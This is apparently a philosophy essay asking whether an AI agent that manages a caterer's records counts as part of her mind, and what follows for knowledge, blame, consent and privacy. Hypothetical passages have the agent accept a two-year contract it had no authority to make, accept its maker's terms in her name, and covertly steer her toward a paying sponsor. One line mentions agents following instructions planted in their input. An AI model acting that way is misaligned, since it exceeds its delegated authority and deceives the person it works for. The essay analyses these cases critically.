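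When Dana gives a customer a correct answer from the file, some credit belongs to whoever supplied the fact, some to the company that built the agent, and perhaps some to the agent. But she still knows the answer once she has read it, just as a person who asks a stranger the time then knows the time, even though the stranger deserves most of the credit. The dispute about credit therefore matters mainly for entries she has not yet read. Jose (2024), in *Extended Mind Hypothesis and Extended Knowledge*, would count such an entry as part of her thinking only if the two formed a loop, much as Piredda requires. A line the agent copied from a website does not meet that condition.

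Farkas (2015), in *Belief may not be a necessary condition for knowledge*, separates knowing from believing. If someone asks whether you know a friend's phone number, you may say "sure" while reaching for your phone. If they asked whether you had any beliefs about the number, you would hardly know what to say. Farkas draws on Edward Craig's idea that people use the word "know" to pick out reliable informants. On this view, Dana could know her customers' allergies without believing anything about them, as long as her records were accurate, up to date and easy to get at. Speed probably matters too. Smart hypothesizes that people will accept a pause of a few seconds from someone who "knows", but that thirty seconds might be too long.

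### Did she know, and did she lie?

After the dinner, the customer might ask Dana, "Did you know I was allergic?" On Farkas's account, the answer depends on what Dana would have said the day before. She would have asked the agent and said there was no allergy, so she did not know, even though the customer's message was in her mailbox. Farkas mentions a Hungarian expression, *rosszul tudja*, for someone who "knows" a thing wrongly, and it would fit Dana after she had asked the agent. The extended mind thesis also implies that she did not know about the allergy, unless it counts a message that was hard to find in practice as part of her mind.

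If the correct note was in the file and Dana did not look, a defender of the extended mind can say that she knew what it said. Farkas can say so too, if the file was reliable enough. On the embedded view, she did not know but could easily have found out. People may blame her on either view, since it is often enough that a person should have known, but accusing her of having known is more serious than accusing her of failing to check.

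Lying is different, because whether Dana lied to a client does not depend on where her mind ends. A lie requires the speaker to be aware, at the time, that what they are saying is false. Suppose Dana forgets that the boathouse has no oven, which is recorded in her file, and promises a client a hot dinner there. A defender of the extended mind can say that she still believed what the file said and yet did not lie. Inga would not be lying either if the address slipped her mind and she gave the wrong one in good faith, although the right one was still somewhere in her memory. The client can find out whether Dana lied by asking what she had read and what she had in mind when she made the promise.

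## Who is responsible when the agent is wrong

Clearing Dana of lying does not clear her of blame, because a person can be to blame for a harm she knew nothing about if she should have known. There are four main answers to the question of who should answer for the dinner:

1. Dana answers for it, as she would if she had forgotten the allergy herself.
2. Dana has an excuse, as she would if a sudden malfunction of her brain had altered her memory.
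3. The company that made the agent answers for it, because it built the faulty part and still controls it.
4. Nobody meets the conditions for blame, so there is a responsibility gap.

Someone who fails the control condition or the knowledge condition at the moment of the harm may have met both earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for locating the fault in an earlier decision like this one. Dana made two such decisions: she handed her customer records to the agent, and week after week she did not check them.

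### As if Dana had forgotten

If Dana had mixed up the two customers in her own head, without using an agent, most people would blame her. She did not choose to mix them up and had no sign that anything was wrong, so on a narrow reading she fails both conditions. People would blame her anyway because a caterer knows how easily anyone confuses two names, and she had control over precautions such as writing allergies down or ringing the customer.

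The extended mind thesis seems to lead to the same conclusion when the mix-up is in the agent's notes. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system so heavily that it counts as part of her mind. The system discriminates against some applicants, for example by gender or ethnicity. They suggest that on the embedded view we would focus on the developer, because Janet was only using opaque software as a tool. On the extended view, Janet's own mind produced the biased decisions, and we usually hold people responsible for decisions made that way.

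They support this with the case of Anna, an architect who works with design software. Nobody credits the software's creator with her buildings. But Anna earns that credit by directing the work, and someone who holds the embedded view can credit her for the same reason, just as everyone credits the painter and not the maker of the brush. Dana wasn't directing anything when the agent confirmed the dinner. If she deserves blame as Anna deserves praise, it has to be for how she set up and supervised the agent.

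People are not responsible for everything their brains produce, so we also can't conclude that Dana is responsible for something just because her own cognitive machinery produced it.

### As if her brain had malfunctioned

Suppose instead that a small stroke overnight left Dana certain that the customer could eat nuts. She would confirm the menu in good faith, and hardly anyone would blame her, because she could not have prevented the stroke and had no reason to distrust a clear memory.

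Yet the memory altered by the stroke is as much a part of the caterer's mind as the muddled one. So even if the agent's notes are part of Dana's mind, we still don't know whether to treat her like the forgetful caterer or the caterer with the stroke. That depends on what warning Dana had and what she could have done about it.

The stroke is a poor comparison on both points. Dana could have read the false line on any day before the dinner, the customer's own message was in the mailbox, and AI agents are widely known to make mistakes. She is more like a caterer whose doctor has told her that her memory is now unreliable. That caterer is to blame if she keeps cooking for allergic customers without checking, even though her bad memory is not her fault. The stroke would be a much better comparison if Dana had checked her records on Friday and found them correct, and the company had then changed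 the memory software overnight.

Even a good excuse would cover only a particular act. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish excusing conditions, such as an honest mistake, from exempting conditions, such as a serious mental disorder or extreme immaturity, which make someone unsuitable to blame at all, at least in some area of life. The stroke would excuse Dana for this dinner, but not for the next one if she knew about the stroke and did nothing.

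### The company that made the agent

The company wrote the software that tidies the agent's memory, let it merge records without approval, and can change it at any time. The company therefore had far more control than Dana over how often such errors happen, although nobody there had heard of her customers.

The knowledge condition leads to a similar result. No employee knew about this allergy, but an engineer who designs a program to merge records can foresee that it will sometimes merge the wrong ones, and that some users will keep medical details in them. By the standard of reasonable foreseeability, the company is probably blameworthy if it did little to prevent such mistakes.

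Counting the agent as part of Dana's mind would not excuse the company. A company that sells a faulty brain implant has to answer for the fault, even though the implant is inside the patient's skull. Clowes and colleagues discuss an app that supplies facts about women's basketball and has a bug that makes some of them wrong. If the app is part of its user's mind, a manufacturer that fixes the bug changes the user's beliefs without asking. But users expect the manufacturer to fix bugs, and leaving one in place may be as bad as malicious tampering. So if Dana's company had received reports of wrongly merged records and ignored them, it would be at fault whether or not the agent is part of her mind.

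*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". A company could also use the extended mind thesis to argue that the agent is an extension of Dana, so its mistakes are hers. Neither excuse works if the company designed or tested the software carelessly, because that carelessness came before the agent did anything for Dana.

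The company may even share the blame for what Dana failed to find out. *Socializing Responsibility* argues that people can form beliefs virtuously and still get them wrong, because they depend on other people and institutions for signs of what is reliable. An institution may then be responsible when a person fails to meet the knowledge condition. If the company had advertised the agent as a safe place for medical details, Dana would have had a sensible reason to trust it and would be less to blame for not checking.

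### Nobody

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a problem created by machines that learn. The manufacturer does not fully control what such a machine does, so it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society then has to either ban the machine or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what it does.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this to AI agents. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do. Neither can the user who writes the prompt, because the agent may make an error, follow instructions that an outsider has planted in its input, or pursue something the user did not intend. The prompt is also only one influence on the agent, alongside the developer's instructions and the results its tools return.

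Anyone who uses an agent gives up some control, because the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way, and that the car must sometimes react too fast to consult anyone.

But a person who does not control each step can still control the arrangement. The owner of a bad-tempered dog cannot predict which visitor it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. Dana could not have predicted that the agent would merge those two records, but she could have told it never to confirm a menu for a new booking without her, and the company could have made that the default. The argument for a gap therefore requires more foresight than people normally need to be blameworthy.

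To get a real gap, suppose instead that Dana checks a sample of her records every month, and that the company has tested its software on thousands of similar names and told users about the remaining risk. A rare combination of circumstances then produces the false line the night before the dinner, and nobody has been careless. Although this could be called an accident, it seems different from a lightning strike, because a human assistant who merged the two records would probably have been careless. The agent has taken over the assistant's job, but nobody can be blamed in the assistant's place.

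In practice, there may more often be too many candidates for blame than too few. People usually hold the operator responsible for an ordinary machine, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and asks whether it should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. In Dana's case, the customer triggered the action by booking a dinner but isn't to blame for it.

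Responsibility can be spread across several people without leaving a gap. If an engineer, a product manager and Dana were each slightly careless, each is slightly to blame, though the customer may feel that their shares of blame do not add up to the harm. People also still blame humans when an AI system is involved. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who gave the AI a leading role still held developers causally responsible.

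*Behind the Paper*, an essay on human–AI "co-agency", recommends examining how people have delegated the work, as well as the machine and the individual user: how much initiative the system has, which decisions it may make, who oversees it and who is responsible. Dana's agent could start and finish a confirmation without her. It could make potentially fatal decisions about food, and nobody reviewed them. As far as we know, nobody had settled who would answer for its mistakes. People made these arrangements, or failed to make better ones, so the original dinner does not look like a responsibility gap.

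### Tracing the fault to an earlier decision

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent system as a chain in which each part is responsible for accepting or rejecting what it receives. The agent, for instance, is responsible for accepting the model's recommendations and for rejecting bad results from its tools. Final responsibility rests with the user, who chose to rely on the chain.

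The chain is useful for finding the faulty step, which here was the merging of two records, but less useful for assigning blame, since nobody can blame a program in the way the customer wants to blame someone. The person who decided to use the agent is to blame for its error only if that decision was a bad one, given what they could foresee. Otherwise, a careful driver who hit a child through no fault of their own would be to blame for having taken up driving.

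Dana's decision to adopt the agent was probably reasonable, since paper files and human memories also contain mistakes. Her decision not to check the allergy notes is much harder to defend. She could have foreseen that a wrong note might make somebody ill, even if she could not have foreseen how it would come to be wrong. Checking would have taken one phone call per booking, and she could have started in any week. Not checking would hardly have been a fault if the notes had covered something harmless, such as the colour of the napkins.

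This is awkward for the extended mind thesis because automatic endorsement is one of its crucial criteria. The less Dana checks the agent, the better it qualifies as part of her mind, but the stronger the case that she was careless. A defender of the thesis can answer that she should have tested the agent before trusting it so completely, and audited it occasionally afterwards. Dana would then be to blame for how she let the agent become part of her mind, much as a boxer who ignored his doctor's advice may be to blame for what he later forgets.

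Tracing becomes less convincing as people come to depend on these systems. Telakivi and colleagues say that when a device has undermined someone's judgement, how we should assess that person depends on whether they opted in and knew the risks. They also say that such devices will be difficult to avoid once essential functions rely on them, and that long use can erode the skills they replace. If all of Dana's competitors used agents, her decision to get one would not have been entirely free. After ten years she might be unable to run the firm without it. That would reduce her blame for relying on the agent, but it would not excuse her for failing to ring one customer.

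Matthias (2016), in *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription*, returned to the problem of responsibility, drawing on Clark and Chalmers. The paper considers a "joint agent", which may be a person together with the computations they have outsourced, or a person working with a semi-autonomous robot. It looks for ways to reconcile common intuitions about responsibility with how such an agent is built, and pays particular attention to people who act under "epistemic disadvantage", which roughly means they lack the knowledge needed to judge what is going on.

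Dana had no way to see how the software decides that two records belong to the same customer. She also had not read the file, although she could have. It seems fair to excuse her ignorance of the software but not her ignorance of the file.

Blame for the dinner is therefore mostly shared, and neither side's fault excuses the other's. Dana is to blame for leaving allergy notes unchecked, and the company is to blame if it let its software rewrite such notes without adequate testing or warning.

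### Devices that give or take away moral agency

So far we have assumed that Dana is someone who can be blamed, but a device might change that too. Telakivi and colleagues count someone as a moral agent if they can make free choices, can deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and are motivated and able to act on the result. For each condition, they describe one person who meets it only with the help of a device and another who stops meeting it because of one. The devices are hypothetical, although the technology for many of them already exists.

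| Condition | A device supplies it | A device takes it away |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has severe borderline personality disorder. A "smart" shirt improves her impulse control enough for her to make her own decisions. | Reko uses an app to plan his days and suggest his messages. In time his choices come from the app and no longer from him. |
| Moral deliberation | Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet reads them for him. | Jari buys a memory enhancer. It begins to show him vivid images of events that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them. |
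| Motivation | Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do but cannot get started until a pump lifts her mood at the right moment. | Sari hands difficult moral decisions to a device. She loses the motivation to follow its prompts because they do not feel like her own. |

Our intuitions about the two columns differ, even though in both a device is doing part of a person's thinking. It seems natural to say that Riku with his helmet is a moral agent in a way that Riku alone is not. But most people would say that Jari is a moral agent whose memory enhancer is getting in his way, not that he and the device together make up a defective moral agent.

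Telakivi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the boundary of a cognitive system from the boundary of an agent. Whether a device is part of someone's cognitive system depends on how the thinking works, while being part of the agent depends on contributing to the capacities that make someone a moral agent. Riku's helmet and Jari's enhancer could both be parts of a cognitive system, but only the helmet is part of an agent because only it contributes to those capacities.

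A single false line does not put the agent outside Dana, because the proposal is about capacities, which last longer than a single success or failure. If Riku's helmet mistakes a frown for a smile one afternoon, it is still what enables him to respond to other people's feelings. So Dana cannot move the boundary to suit herself, saying "I never forget an allergy" after a hundred good dinners and "the software did it" after the bad one.

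The proposal does not make the agent part of Dana either. She could choose, deliberate and act before she had the agent, and she still can. Jari's case is the closest to hers, since his device also connects people and events wrongly. But Jari reasons from his false memories. The line about nuts never entered Dana's thinking, and she did not use her judgement, though there was nothing wrong with it.

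Reko may better illustrate where heavy use of an agent could lead, but he is probably still a moral agent. A man who lets a domineering friend run his life has given up a lot of control, but he can usually take it back. Telakivi and colleagues accept that Reko would probably recover his abilities if he quit. They also define AI extenders as devices with no autonomy, so their account fits Dana's agent better when it reminds her of something than when it answers her mail.

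### An extended mind without an extended agent

One can go further and argue that the agent is always just the human being, even if the mind extends:

1. An autonomous agent has to experience itself as the source of its actions and be aware of its reasons for them.
2. This requires consciousness.
3. Consciousness does not extend into notebooks or software.
4. So when a person and a tool form one cognitive system, only the person is an autonomous agent, and only the person deserves praise or blame.

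The third premise comes from Chalmers, who thinks that information must be directly available for controlling behaviour to be conscious. The information in Otto's notebook has to pass through his eyes first. Chalmers can therefore hold that one of Otto's standing beliefs is in the notebook while his consciousness stays in his head.

Suppose Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by reading his notebook. If the agent were Otto plus the notebook, it seems that a court would have to punish both, and that the criminal would no longer exist if someone burned the notebook. Almost everyone would say that Otto did it and should be punished. The example shows how far the idea of an extended agent is from our ordinary practice, but it doesn't prove the idea wrong, since a theory can have strange consequences and still be true.

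The first premise is open to question. People do many things without feeling that they are the source of them, such as changing gear on a familiar road, and we still hold them responsible. We also hold people responsible for things they failed to do, as when a babysitter forgets a child's allergy. So the argument gives a good reason to blame people and not notebooks, but it does not settle what people are to blame for.

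It does help with the emails that Dana's agent sends on its own. Suppose a man steering a wheelchair by brain signals intends to turn left, but a fault makes the device take over, and it happens to turn left. The chair goes where he wants, but he does not turn it. Similarly, many of the agent's emails contain what Dana would have wanted to write, but she did not decide to send them. If she is responsible for the confirmation, it is because she let the agent send such messages, not because sending this one was her own act.

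Harris also argues that the self does not extend beyond its usual limits, because no plausible account of what makes someone the same person over time allows it to. Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, takes the opposite view and describes individuals as "merely one of many possible loci of cognition, action, and responsibility". Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility and would assign it to "extended agencies", which are made up of human and nonhuman parts.

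On Hanson's view, Dana, her agent and the company's software could be responsible together. This view is useful for preventing the next accident, because the harm came from how the parts worked together. It is less convincing as an account of blame, because the similarity between two customers' names was also a cause, and a similarity can't be blamed. If the customer wants an apology, only the people involved can give one.

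### Does it matter whether the agent is part of her mind?

Clowes and colleagues give no simple answer. In Janet's case, the choice between the extended and embedded views seems to affect who is responsible, but they also say that "some" ethical concerns remain whichever view one takes. Telakivi and colleagues cite them for the stronger claim that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation are the same on either view.

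For the dinner, the stronger claim is nearly right. On the extended view, Dana may have had a false belief about the customer, and we have to ask whether she acquired it carelessly. On the embedded view, she had a faulty tool, and we have to ask whether she used it carelessly. Either way, the relevant evidence is what she could have foreseen, how easily she could have checked and how much was at stake. The same is true of Janet. Calling the system a tool does not excuse her if she had good reason to suspect it of bias, nor does calling it part of her mind make her guilty if she had no way of finding out.

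Other philosophers think the moral stakes are a reason to choose one view over the other. Farina and Lavazza argued in 2022 that the extended view is ethically preferable because it is more inclusive and progressive. It treats a device that someone depends on as part of that person, not as a crutch. They also think it would be unjust to hold a person fully responsible for failing at a task without the device they had always used for it. Cassinadri replied that the extended mind thesis has moral implications only when combined with further assumptions. We can protect people's devices as carefully as their brains without claiming that the devices are parts of their minds. Farina and Lavazza stood by their position in a short response.

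Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, set out the general form of such arguments:

1. If a view is more useful and preferable on ethical and practical grounds, we should accept it.
2. For a person who is closely integrated with a tool, the extended view and the embedded view have different moral implications.
3. The implications of the extended view are morally better.
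4. So we should accept the extended view, even if we have no other good reason to prefer it.

The first premise is the weak point, because a view can be good for people and still be false. For example, everyone would be better off if Dana had remembered the allergy, but that is not evidence that she did.

The third premise is doubtful too. Caroline King and Karina Vold argue that the embedded view gives too little credit to students with learning disabilities who use assistive tools, because it counts only what their brains do. Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that using a tool well takes skills that deserve credit, including keeping track of one's own thinking. Likewise, someone who takes the embedded view can blame Dana for supervising her agent badly without claiming that its mistake happened in her mind.

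The classification matters more if the agent's notes were right. Suppose the file said "severe nut allergy" in a line Dana had once dictated, and the agent overlooked it when it confirmed the menu. On the extended view, Dana still believed the customer was allergic, which may be enough to meet the knowledge condition, while on the embedded view she had forgotten. So whether the customer could fairly accuse her of having known would depend partly on whether the file counts as part of her mind.

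The classification might also affect what other people owe Dana. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with needs a proportionate justification, even if the system only supports their thinking. But if the agent's notes are part of Dana's mind, a company that rewrites them overnight is changing her memory as well as a product she pays for.

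## Consent given through an agent and consent to changes in it

Dana's agent accepted a supplier's new terms without asking her, which raises the question of whether an agent's "yes" counts as its user's. She may object if a company rewrites her notes without asking her, but that is a separate problem of consent, about what people may do to the agent without the user's permission.

### Whose "yes" was it?

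Consent normally requires that a person has the relevant information, understands it and decides voluntarily. Dana had not seen the supplier's terms, so she could not have understood them. Nobody pressured her, but she did not decide anything either.

Suppose the terms raise the delivery charge by two pounds and also commit Dana to buying all her vegetables from this supplier for two years. Even if the agent is part of Dana's mind, that shows at most that she knew the terms. She could know them without accepting either change, just as Inga can know exactly what a museum membership costs without joining.

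If, however, Dana had told the agent to accept any delivery charge under ten pounds, she would have agreed to the new charge in advance, as a bidder in an online auction agrees to pay any price up to the maximum they enter. The bidder's agreement does not depend on the auction site being part of their mind.

It is more natural to treat the agent as Dana's authorised representative. A human assistant can accept a small price increase without consulting her, and the acceptance commits her because she gave the assistant that job. On this reading, Dana has to understand and freely accept the range of deals the agent may make for her, but she doesn't have to understand each one. Telling it to answer the mail and place orders probably covers the delivery charge, but hardly a two-year commitment, which a sensible assistant would have asked about.

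So the best reading is that Dana did not consent to the two-year commitment at all. She may still owe the supplier something, since it received a clear acceptance from the address that always handles her orders. A court might even hold her to the contract under the statutes on electronic agents, but that would not show that she consented, because people can be bound by an agreement they never knowingly made.

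Some decisions are too personal to leave to a representative when the person can still decide. A surgeon can't operate on Dana just because her agent ticked the box on the consent form, even if she would have ticked it herself. Consent is hardest to settle when the patient can't be asked.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient loses the capacity to decide about treatment, a relative or other surrogate usually has to decide instead. In many places the surrogate should follow "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and the moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way.

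Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would have wanted, and many find the decision very stressful. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor based on large surveys. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use characteristics that correlate with treatment preferences, such as age, gender and religious affiliation. Critics objected that relying on a forecast about similar people fails to respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4, a language model that developers would train further on the patient's own data, such as emails and health records.

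As of April 2026, nobody had finished building and testing the P4. But Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point to a similar prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as typical estimates for human surrogates or better. Its developers included Starke and Jox, who had criticised the P4 proposal. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to supplement surrogates, not replace them.

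Annoni (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment, so even a tool that predicted the patient's wishes perfectly would not guarantee it. For example, if matching a patient's values were enough, it would be acceptable for a doctor to secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the patient would probably have wanted it. Annoni would instead justify such tools because they could honour the patient's identity and relieve surrogates.

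In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that a competent patient's current choice has priority, and that deception undermines it. When the patient can no longer choose, doctors should turn to any advance directive, and then to the patient's known values. They add that if respect for autonomy always required explicit consent at the time, emergency treatment of unconscious people would violate it too. Marchegiani (2026) reports in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that Annoni found this unconvincing and insists that the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination.

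Part of the dispute is about what "autonomy" means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which involves weighing the options and deciding, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires only that the treatment fits the patient's preferences. A good predictor could serve authenticity, but neither it nor a human surrogate can provide sovereignty. Consent is an exercise of sovereignty, so a correct prediction may be a good reason for a treatment without being the patient's consent.

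Even if the predictor were part of the patient's mind, the preferences it recorded would not be consent. If a patient had relied for years on an agent that met all four criteria, an extended mind theorist could say that the patient's wish to avoid a ventilator still exists in the agent's notes, as Otto's belief exists in his notebook. The notes would then record a real preference and not just a guess about one. But having a preference doesn't mean agreeing to a particular option, since someone can want a holiday and still turn down the one on offer.

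Marchegiani has a more practical objection, and gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and has left no directive. If Alice recently wrote to a friend that she dreaded living on a machine, her family should read that message, with its date and context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will answer with what people generally say, possibly in Alice's own style. And if she wrote for years that her church forbids withdrawing life support, but recently told a friend she had doubts, the model will probably repeat the view that appears most often.

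Marchegiani proposes that software find Alice's exact words on both sides and that the family weigh them. This makes the evidence much easier to check, but Marchegiani admits that it also exposes more of her private life. The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many small remarks can together be good evidence of a preference that no single message states.

Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that people could correct and approve while still competent. The prediction would then lead to an actual decision by the person. Dana's agent could likewise have drafted a reply to the supplier's contract for her to approve. In one respect, the case for relying on a prediction is weaker for Dana than for the patient, because the best reason for guessing what patients want is that nobody can ask them, and Dana could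 have been reached by phone.

### Could damaging an agent be an assault?

If the agent is part of Dana's mind, anyone who changes it may need her consent for much the same reason that a surgeon does. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, take this idea as far as the law of assault:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
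2. A device can be such a part if it is integrated with the person in the right way.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos support the first premise with a British legal precedent on bodily injury, which covers the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think this wording leaves open what the parts are made of. But the same passage names the organs, the nervous system and the brain, and was surely not written with laptops in mind.

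For the second premise, they require continuous two-way feedback between person and device, so a list of phone numbers on a SIM card does not qualify. To show what does, they describe a hacker who disables two people's laptops with malware. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. On their view, the hacker has only damaged the first person's property but has assaulted the second person.

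Their most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, who has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. If they had damaged the device and scrambled the colours he hears, without injuring his body, "property damage" would seem too weak a term. But one can easily have that intuition about Harbisson without extending it to Dana, because his device is fixed to his bone and gives him a sense he would otherwise lack, while her agent runs on a company's computers.

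Carter and Palermos reject the objection that people can replace a laptop. By the same reasoning, they argue, once bionic limbs work as well as real ones, an attack in which someone loses a natural limb would be only property damage. They accept that backups make damage to today's hardware less serious, but this only moves the worry to the online accounts that hold the backups. Dana's notes are in such an account, so she would lose an afternoon if a thief took her phone, but months of records if a hacker wiped her agent's memory and its backups.

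Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, doubts that the word "assault" adds anything, because it is either only a new label that follows from the thesis or rests on the mistaken idea that our right against assault protects us more strongly than our right against property damage. This objection seems right, since burning a novelist's only manuscript can be far worse than shoving the novelist, even if the manuscript is not part of the novelist's mind. Wiping Dana's notes is serious because she depends on them. Carter and Palermos's argument also requires intentional harm, so it covers the hacker but not a company that loses her notes in a careless update.

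### Updates, closures and price rises

Most changes to an agent come from the company that runs it, usually with good intentions. Clowes and colleagues quote Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who argue that manufacturers should not update an AI extender, discontinue it or access its data without informed consent. On a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, "modifying an AI extender should be compared to modifying the brain".

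This rule would be hard to follow. Even an update that only rearranges an app's functions can slow down a practised user, so it is hard to exempt minor changes. But some updates close security holes that might otherwise let someone tamper with the user's notes. Many apps also depend on outside services that keep changing, so an app may stop working if the user refuses an update. Consent given under those conditions is not very voluntary.

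Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then redesigns the app for millions of users and can no longer afford to run the original. Someone who adds up the benefits might approve of the change, but someone who thinks it is always wrong to damage a person's mind would not. On the embedded view, the testers have lost a tool, not part of their memory. Even so, the company encouraged vulnerable people to depend on something it might withdraw, and should have warned them before they started.

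If the price of Dana's agent doubles, the extended view implies that the company is charging her more for access to her own memory. On the embedded view, this is an ordinary price rise, which she can refuse by leaving. But leaving may now mean losing her customer records, so she agrees to the new price less freely than she agreed to the original one. On either view, she would regain much of that freedom if she could take her notes to another service.

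The company would probably announce the new price by email, and Dana's agent, which answers her email, might accept its own maker's terms in her name. A human representative who worked for the company could not fairly do this, however much authority Dana had given them. The problem is worse if the agent counts as part of her mind, because the company could then obtain her consent by changing the part of her that gives it.

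### Who may read the notes

If the extended mind thesis is true, anyone who opens Otto's notebook while he is asleep can find out some of his beliefs. Clowes and colleagues point out that when the notes are in the cloud, a company, a hacker or a government could do this at any time. Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind the notes extend should have access to them, which Clowes and colleagues call the "For My Eyes Only" principle.

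They see two problems with the principle. First, some resources are public, such as the machine-readable version of Wikipedia, which might be part of many people's minds at once and is accurate partly because everyone can inspect it. Second, a company that wants to obey the principle has to know which files belong to someone's mind. That depends on how the person uses them, so the company would have to watch its users closely to respect their privacy. It could avoid this by protecting all private files equally, but then the protection would no longer depend on the extended mind thesis.

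Dana's file also contains her customers' medical details. Her kitchen staff need to read it, and the allergic customer has good reason to want to see and correct it. If the file counted as the private contents of Dana's mind, she would have too much control over information about other people.

The law can strongly protect people's devices without accepting the thesis. Carter and Palermos discuss *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the warrantless search of an arrested man's phone. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the court did not have to decide whether a phone is part of its owner's mind, because the amount of private information people keep on their phones was reason enough for the ruling.

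### Cognitive colonization

Someone who can read an agent's notes may also be able to change them or influence what the agent suggests. Clowes and colleagues describe a person on a diet whose AI extender, which has learned their old habits, keeps showing them takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. The system may just be slow to adapt. It would be much worse if a restaurant had secretly paid for the offers.

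Clowes and colleagues show that a ban on all hidden changes to a person's extended mind would go too far. If one partner's memory can be part of the other's mind, as Clark and Chalmers allowed, then under such a ban neither could quietly change their own mind without wronging the other.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, use "cognitive colonization" to describe a more intimate kind of influence, in which a company's aims enter the user's thinking from inside. Psychologists distinguish between System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The paper adds System 0, which is AI that selects and ranks information before either of the others begins. Google's AI Overviews, for example, select the main points on a topic before the reader has opened any website.

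For System 0 to colonize someone, four conditions have to hold:

1. The system is integrated into the person's thinking, so that they take its results for their own judgments and keep them even when the system is gone.
2. Somebody else's aims shape those results.
3. The person would not endorse the results on reflection.
4. The person cannot see the influence while using the system.

Suppose the company takes money from a flour mill, and the agent puts that mill at the top of Dana's list, always with a plausible reason. After a year she recommends the flour to her friends and believes she chose it for its quality. She could have stopped deferring to an expert she knowingly relied on, and she might have noticed manipulation from outside, such as a salesman pressing her. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think colonization, as in Dana's case, is more threatening because there is no outside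 authority for her to refuse.

The agent's unsupervised actions do not fit this description. If it orders the mill's flour overnight, the company's aims have influenced what Dana stocks but not how she thinks, so the agent is acting as her disloyal representative.

Their account has to explain how something can be both part of a person and a foreign power. They reply that a person's own intuitions sometimes work against what the person would endorse, but that System 1 is "native" because it grew up with the person in a biological brain. System 0 is integrated without being native, like a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but was not born one. This fits badly with the parity principle, on which it should not matter whether a process happens in the brain. It would be better to ask who controls the system's aims. An implant in Dana's head that secretly served the flour mill would be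 just as foreign to her.

As evidence, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with the help of a biased AI system and kept repeating its bias after they stopped using it. This shows that the influence lasted, but not that the system had been part of anyone's mind, since pupils can also keep a biased teacher's opinions for life. A bias that remains after the system is gone is presumably in people's brains, as the embedded view would predict. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues themselves call colonization a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet cleanly isolated.

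Most of the worry remains even if the extended mind thesis is false. On the embedded view, the agent is not part of Dana's thinking, but it still shapes what she thinks. The mill has paid for an influence that she can't see and would object to if she knew about it. She has the same complaint against the company as she would have against a human adviser who took secret commissions.

The two views describe the wrong differently. Clowes and colleagues report that extended mind theorists object that the embedded view does too little for people's autonomy and dignity, while their opponents think the extended view wrongly treats claims about property as claims about persons. But on either view, Dana could have consented to the steering if the company had told her about it in words she actually read. She might have accepted sponsored suggestions in return for a cheaper service, as newspaper readers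 accept advertisements.

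## Experiments and surveys on reliance, ownership and blame

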